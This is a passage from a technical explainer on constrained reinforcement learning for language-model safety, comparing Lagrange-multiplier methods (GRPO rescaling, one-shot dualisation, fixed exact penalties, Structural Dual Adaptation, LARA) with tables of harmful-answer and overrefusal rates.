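In Han's runs with standard GRPO, the harm multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 even with corrected readings, while the estimated rate of harmful answers stayed at 15 to 21 percent. Held-out harm averaged 10.2 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for standard GRPO without limits.

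The cancellation is exact only because the reward and the penalty both depend on p. In the more general case, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* shows that λ still reaches the policy, but one multiplier can change the weight of everything else. If training combines a reward with several penalties and then rescales the total, each part has an effective weight of

its multiplier × its standard deviation / standard deviation of the total

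Suppose the reward and cost A each have a standard deviation of 1, cost B has a standard deviation of 3, and the three vary independently. If the reward and A each have a weight of 1 and B has none, the total has a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the reward and A each have an effective weight of 0.71. Raising B's multiplier to 1 increases the total's standard deviation to about 3.32. B then has an effective weight of 0.90, and the other two drop to 0.30 each. Strengthening B has therefore more than halved A's influence, including its influence relative to the KL penalty. The drop varies by prompt, since it doesn't happen in groups where all answers have the same B cost.

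The paper's remedy is to rescale the reward and each cost separately before multiplying them by their weights. A's weight then stays at 1 when B's multiplier rises. The multipliers work as the developer expects, although this doesn't exactly restore the original Lagrangian, because each part is still measured in standard deviations.

In a grid world with lava and a battery that runs down, rescaling the total drove both kinds of violation almost to zero early in training, well below the permitted 1 percent, even though the learned multipliers were small. Separate rescaling let violations rise towards the limit. A driving test, which required 99 percent of routes to stay on drivable ground, had the opposite problem of too many violations. With the total rescaled, the multiplier for this constraint nearly reached its maximum, yet only 88.7 percent of routes complied in real scenes. Separate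 rescaling raised this to 92.8 percent.

The team also trained language models to solve school mathematics problems in as few words as possible, with a constraint on correctness. When the total score was rescaled, the 7-billion-parameter model gave answers of about 120 tokens and got 73.1 percent right. When the scores were rescaled separately, its answers averaged 257 tokens and it got 88.7 percent right. A standard constrained method that doesn't use groups got 89.1 percent right, so the weakness comes from how GRPO combines the scores, not from constraints in general.

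### Calibrating the readings and keeping the multiplier

Han's method fixes both the biased reading and the lost multiplier. An independent language model first labels a few hundred responses sampled during an unconstrained training run. Han then fits a calibration map, which converts each raw probability into the actual rate of harmful responses or refusals at that probability. The map never reverses the order of two scores. With 200 labels per question, it reduced the bias to about one percentage point.

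Only the penalty and the multiplier update use the calibrated values. The basic reward keeps the raw scores because the map gives all scores within certain ranges the same value, which would hide small differences between answers. In a test with Jev, Han also used the map in the basic reward, and harmful answers rose from 5.7 to 7.0 percent.

To keep λ in the policy's updates, Han tried leaving the rewards unscaled and rescaling each part separately. The table gives harm on 1,037 adversarial prompts and overrefusal on 100 benign queries that look risky, averaged over three runs with the frozen language model as scorer.

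| Training | Final λ for harm | Final λ for refusals | Harmful answers | Refusals of benign queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | None | None | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Separate rescaling, raw readings | 2.10 | 2.42 | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Separate rescaling, calibrated readings | 1.92 | 0.00 | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Unscaled, raw readings | 2.96 | 2.90 | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| Unscaled, calibrated readings | 2.48 | 0.01 | 6.1% | 4.0% |

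The full method cut harmful answers from 8.9 to 4.8 percent, with a reduction in every run. On HADES, a benchmark that hides harmful intent in images and was not used in training, the rate fell from 28.9 to 12.8 percent. Refusals of benign queries rose by almost 3 points but stayed well within the 10 percent limit, and on a wider set of 400 benign queries the refusal rate was at most 2 percent. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests cut harmful answers to 5.0 percent but made it refuse 25 percent of the risky-looking benign queries.

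These runs also provide some evidence against oscillation. With calibrated readings, the refusal multiplier stayed near zero throughout training. Ten updates with a 30 percent refusal rate would have raised it to about 1, so the policy can't have gone through a long overcautious phase on those queries. But 80 updates may be too few to reveal a slow cycle, and the model started without much overrefusal.

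The path of λ during training still affected the final level of harm. In one run with Jev, λ, the harm multiplier, rose to 2.0 and then fell to 1.4, and harm ended at 7.6 percent. Training with λ fixed at 2 gave a similar 8.1 percent, but fixing it at the final value of 1.42 gave 12.0 percent, about the same as training with no limit. Eighty updates were probably too few for the policy to converge at that weight.

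### Telling the causes apart

The average cost and λ aren't enough to identify the cause. A developer also needs the share of answers that are unsafe, the refusal rates for safe and dangerous prompts, and a few hundred independently labelled answers to check the cost model. If λ is rising without apparent effect, training two copies from the same checkpoint with different fixed values of λ would show whether λ changes the policy. Several causes can act together, as they did in Han's first runs.

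| Cause | Measured average cost | Multiplier λ | Refusals | Would PID control help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Swings to both sides of the limit | Swings, lagging behind the cost | Overrefusal and harmful answers peak at different times | Yes, with suitable gains |
| Offsetting in the average | Steady, at or below the limit | Steady, or falling to zero | Some safe prompts get refusals and some dangerous ones get answers, in the same checkpoints | No, because the controller sees no breach |
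| Harm readings too high | At the limit, or stuck above it | Settles too high, or climbs to its cap | Overrefusal persists, mainly on prompts that the cost model misjudges | No, it would enforce the same wrong limit |
| Harm readings too low | At the limit, or below it | Settles too low, or falls to zero | Too few refusals of dangerous prompts throughout | No, for the same reason |
| Cancelled multiplier | Stays above the limit | Keeps rising | Hardly change as λ rises | No, a quicker λ would cancel in the same way |

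## Methods that do without a running multiplier

In ordinary constrained training, the policy's cost changes the multiplier λ, and λ changes the policy. PID control and optimistic updates keep this loop but make λ respond sooner. Other methods break the loop by finding λ before training, fixing it, recalculating it for each batch, or leaving the model unchanged and applying λ when it answers.

### Finding the multiplier before training

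Under a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the best policy for any λ. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, used this formula to estimate how harmful that ideal policy would be without training it. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample many answers to each prompt from the reference model, and score their reward and cost.
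2. For a trial value of λ, weight each answer by exp((r − λc)/β), as the formula does. The weighted average cost is an estimate of the ideal policy's cost.
3. Adjust λ until this estimate equals the cost limit, or leave λ at zero if the policy meets the limit without a penalty.
4. Train the model once on the fixed score r − λc.

In the earlier house question, a detailed answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −3. Suppose the reference model gives each answer half the time, β is 1 and the limit is 0.

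| λ | Ideal probability of the detailed answer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 3.67 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 2.44 |
| 0.47 | 43% | 0 |
| 1 | 2% | −2.87 |

Every row comes from the same two scored answers, so finding the right λ takes only arithmetic.

The search can't get stuck at a wrong value because it minimises a convex function, the dual function:

D(λ) = λd + β × average over prompts of ln(average over reference answers of exp((r − λc)/β))

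D(λ) is the highest value of the training objective that any policy can reach at that λ. For a single policy, the objective is a straight line in λ. D follows whichever line is highest at each λ, so it is convex, and any local minimum is also its lowest point overall. Its slope is the limit minus the average cost of the best policy at that λ. If the lowest point is at a positive λ, that policy's average cost therefore equals the limit there.

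Huang and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, using 1,000 prompts and 128 answers to each. They calculated λ for eight target improvements in average cost, then trained a model for each with DPO on artificial preferences. They picked the winner of each pair of existing answers at random, with odds that depended on the difference in r − λc. At λ = 0.75, the predicted improvement was 2.82, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the trained model was 2.49 to 3.07. The prediction fell inside the interval or on its edge for six of the eight models. The other two were slightly safer than predicted.

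The calculated λ is right for the ideal policy, which a real network may not reach. If training on the house question ended with the model giving the detailed answer 50 percent of the time instead of 43, the average cost would be 0.5. A running multiplier would then rise, but here λ stays at 0.47 and the model keeps breaking the limit. In the experiments the gap was small, even though the team trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA).

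The gap could be larger when a strict limit moves the policy far from the reference model, because the sample then contains few answers like the ones the policy should give. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable estimate, but with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, λ came out too high, especially for strict limits. When λ is too high, the model is more cautious than the developer asked for.

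The main added work is sampling and scoring 128,000 answers, which a developer can reuse for other limits and other values of β. Training then took about 15 hours per model on one GPU, which Huang and colleagues estimate is at least 25 percent less than comparable methods with a running multiplier need.

A developer could also start a running multiplier λ at the calculated value. λ would still rise while the policy adapted to it, but the run would avoid most of the usual build-up, and the update rule could correct any error in that value.

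### A fixed penalty that stops at the limit

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, a 2025 paper that its authors later revised, keeps λ constant but charges only for the excess over the limit:

maximise R − λ × max(0, C − d)

The penalty depends only on how far the policy currently exceeds the limit, so the method needs no running total. Unlike an ordinary fixed weight, the penalty doesn't keep pushing for safer answers when the policy is already well inside the limit.

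Mathematicians call such a penalty exact, because a large enough finite weight gives the same solution as the constraint. The weight has to exceed the right multiplier, which is the rate at which reward rises with allowed cost at the limit. In the worked example, where x measures how readily the policy complies with risky requests, the right multiplier is 0.5, so any fixed λ above 0.5 puts the best x exactly at the limit of 1.

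Developers don't know the right multiplier λ in advance, so the paper gives a rule for choosing it from the rewards. If no reward exceeds R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so it scores at least zero. A policy over the limit by more than ε scores less than R_max − λε, which is at most zero, so it can't be the best one.

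This assumes that the average reward isn't negative. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the weight has to be twice as large. The rule can also require very heavy penalties, such as a λ of 100 when rewards are between 0 and 10 and ε is 0.1. In practice, the team chose a moderate λ by trial.

The theorem describes the best policy, but training moves in steps, and the full penalty switches on and off at the limit. This is what happens in the worked example with a policy step size of 0.1:

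| Fixed λ | Range in which x keeps moving | Average x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.99 to 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.85 to 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 30 | −1.9 to 1.0 | −0.1 |

With λ at 30, a single update made while x is above the limit pushes x far below it, and x then takes 27 steps to return. So switching alone can cause chatter, even without any memory of past breaches, and a heavy penalty can make the policy overcautious on average. The swings shrink roughly in proportion to the policy's step size, so a learning rate that falls to zero would remove them. Delayed measurements make the swings worse. With λ at 2 and cost readings five updates old, x swings between 0.26 and 1.24. Optimisers for language models limit the size of each update, which should prevent jumps as extreme as the jump in the last row.

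The team's own test of λ is consistent with this. With λ fixed at 30, every response scored as safe, including those to jailbreak prompts, which try to get around safety training, but many responses became much less helpful. In theory, a heavier weight doesn't reduce helpfulness, because the penalty is zero within the limit. Overshoot during training is one possible explanation for the loss. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts were unsafe. The paper attributes this to the changing λ, but the weights were also much lower than 30.

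### A new cost model and a refusal test

The paper also replaces Safe RLHF's cost model, which learns from both rankings and safe-or-unsafe labels. K answers to one prompt give K(K − 1)/2 possible comparisons but only K labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels. In the paper's example, five answers are enough to push a safe answer's cost above zero just because another answer is safer. However, the example counts only comparisons with safer answers, and comparisons with harmful ones would lower the cost.

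The new cost model is a classifier that learns from labels alone. On 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF test data, the old model marked all 534 unsafe answers as unsafe, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A new model trained on Safe RLHF's data missed 8 unsafe answers and wrongly marked 22 safe ones as unsafe. The old model's result is hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' first round, in which about half of Alpaca's answers scored as safe. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or different cut-offs.

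To separate the effect of the cost model from that of the penalty, the team trained all four combinations and had people judge the responses:

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Running multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Old | Fixed, above the limit only | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Running multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed, above the limit only | 93.6% | 90.3% |

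Dropping the running multiplier helped a little with the old cost model and a lot with the new one. The test prompts came from the team's own evaluation set, which resembles the new cost model's training data, so the larger gain may not carry over to other prompts.

XSTest provides an outside check and a measure of overrefusal. Human reviewers found that the full method refused 25 of the 250 safe prompts and complied with 9 of the 200 harmful ones. Safe RLHF refused 29 and complied with 21. The new method reduced underrefusal by more than half but barely changed overrefusal. Safe RLHF's refusal rate on safe prompts also casts some doubt on the criticism of the old cost model. If that model really marked nine in ten safe answers as unsafe, a policy trained on it should have refused far more than 12 percent of safe prompts.

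### Recalculating the penalty from each batch

Structural Dual Adaptation, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, removes both the running total and the multiplier step size. After each batch of episodes, it sets λ to the value that minimises

g(λ) = τ × ln(average of exp((R − λC)/τ)) + λ × (d − average C) + λ²/(2k)

Here R and C are the total reward and cost of a single episode, and τ and k are settings. The first term is a soft maximum, which gives more weight to episodes that score well after the penalty. The middle term is the usual one and is linear in λ, so on its own it would make the best λ jump from zero to its maximum at the cost limit. The last term turns that straight line into a bowl-shaped curve, so the best λ changes smoothly.

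At the lowest point, unless λ is at zero or its cap,

λ = k × (average cost + weighted cost − limit)

where the weighted cost counts episodes with a high R − λC more heavily. The software finds this λ by ternary search, which discards a third of the remaining range in each round. Fifteen rounds narrow a range of 0 to 10 down to about 0.02.

Cost enters the formula twice, so the penalty can start before the policy reaches the limit. If every episode has a cost of 15 and the limit is 25, the sum in brackets is 15 + 15 − 25 = 5, and λ is already positive. A derivative term in PID control can also act early, but it relies on comparing noisy costs from different updates.

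The drawback of computing λ from the current batch alone is that the cost can settle above or below the limit. A running total keeps changing until the cost equals the limit, but this λ holds the policy there only if k equals the right multiplier divided by the weighted cost. In the worked example, if every answer costs x, the right k is 0.5. With k at 0.25, x settles at 1.25, and with k at 1, it settles at 0.8.

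A large k can also cause instability. Yu and colleagues prove convergence for policies simple enough to store as a table, under the condition

(how much the policy changes per unit of λ) × (how much λ changes per unit of policy) < 1

The proof assumes the policy adapts almost fully before each change in λ. In the worked example, the best x moves by 2 when λ moves by 1, and λ moves by 2k when x moves by 1. The condition requires the product of these, 4k, to be below 1, so k must be below 0.25, but meeting the limit exactly requires k to be 0.5. More curvature in the reward would make it possible to meet both requirements. In their theory, a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random provides this curvature. The condition is stricter than necessary for gradual training. With a policy step size of 0.1, x settles at 1 without oscillating when k is 0.5.

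Yu and colleagues tested the method only on simulated control tasks. In HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees through first-person images, the method met the cost limit and earned a higher average reward than a human baseline in 6 of 18 combinations of task and difficulty. In four of those six, its cost was also lower than the human baseline's. They also report that the method kept costs closer to the limit, with competitive rewards.

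Applying the method to language models would raise a new problem, because its penalty depends on where the cost scale puts zero. Adding 10 to every cost and to the limit would change nothing under the ordinary rule, but it would raise the method's λ. At Safe RLHF's limit of −3, a policy whose answers all cost −2 would exceed the limit but get no penalty, since −2 − 2 + 3 is negative. The problem doesn't arise in the theory, where costs are assumed never to be negative. A developer could shift the scale so that no cost is negative, but would then have to choose the size of the shift.

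### Choosing among answers at the time of use

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (July 2026) uses the same dual function as one-shot dualisation but never trains the policy on the result. Its method, LARA, samples 20 answers to a prompt from a frozen model and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

To calibrate λ, the team sampled 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and ran a binary search. Binary search works here because the ideal policy's cost never rises as λ rises. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamplings of the data, which took about two minutes, and set λ to the 97.5th percentile of the results. This biases λ towards safety in case later prompts differ from the calibration set.

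These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B at several limits:

| Cost limit | λ | Average cost of the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No λ is enough | – |

LARA met every limit it could reach. λ rises steeply near the end because LARA can only choose among answers the model already gives. The calibration shows this before anyone uses the model, whereas a running multiplier would keep climbing during training.

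LARA can't oscillate the way training does, because the model is frozen and doesn't change in response to λ. However, λ is right only for a particular mix of prompts. Suppose half the calibration prompts resemble the house question and the other half are harmless, with a cost of −3 whatever the model answers. A λ of 0.17 is then enough for the ideal policy to meet a cost limit of 0. If every later prompt resembles the house question, the same λ gives an average cost of about 3. Recalibrating would correct this late, but it wouldn't start a cycle.

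On BeaverTails, a set of safety test prompts, LARA gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model frozen. Safe RLHF, which uses a running multiplier, produced the best model in this comparison. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing λ made little difference to LARA's scores. The judge's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for separate scoring models, so they may not capture the trade-off that λ controls.

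The method requires less training, but it must sample 20 answers and compute 40 scores for each reply. Sampling fewer answers than in the calibration would make λ too high.

### How the four methods compare

| Method | What λ depends on | Main settings to choose | If the prompts change | Evidence on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot dualisation | Reference answers sampled before training | Number of answers per prompt | Needs a new λ and new training | Predicted the average cost of 7-billion-parameter models well |
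| Fixed penalty above the limit | The developer's choice | λ and the policy's step size | The penalty switches on if the training cost passes the limit | Safer than Safe RLHF, with similar overrefusal |
| Structural Dual Adaptation | The current batch | k, τ, the cap and the zero of the cost scale | λ adjusts at the next batch | None |
| LARA | Answers sampled for calibration | Number of answers per reply | Needs a new λ but no training | Met all reachable limits, but Safe RLHF had the better balance |

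None of the four methods keeps a running total of past breaches, and each loses some benefit of doing so. A running multiplier finds the right penalty without advance sampling, corrects for a network that falls short of the ideal policy, and follows changes in the training prompts. The fixed penalty and Structural Dual Adaptation still react to the current policy, so late or noisy measurements can disturb them.

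One-shot dualisation may be most useful for testing whether a running multiplier causes the oscillation. A developer could use it to set a fixed λ for a control run, then compare that run with one that starts from the same model and updates λ as usual. If only the second run alternated between needless refusals and harmful answers, the running multiplier would be the likely cause. Of the three methods with results on language models, only the fixed penalty has a reported count of needless refusals, and that count covers only finished models.
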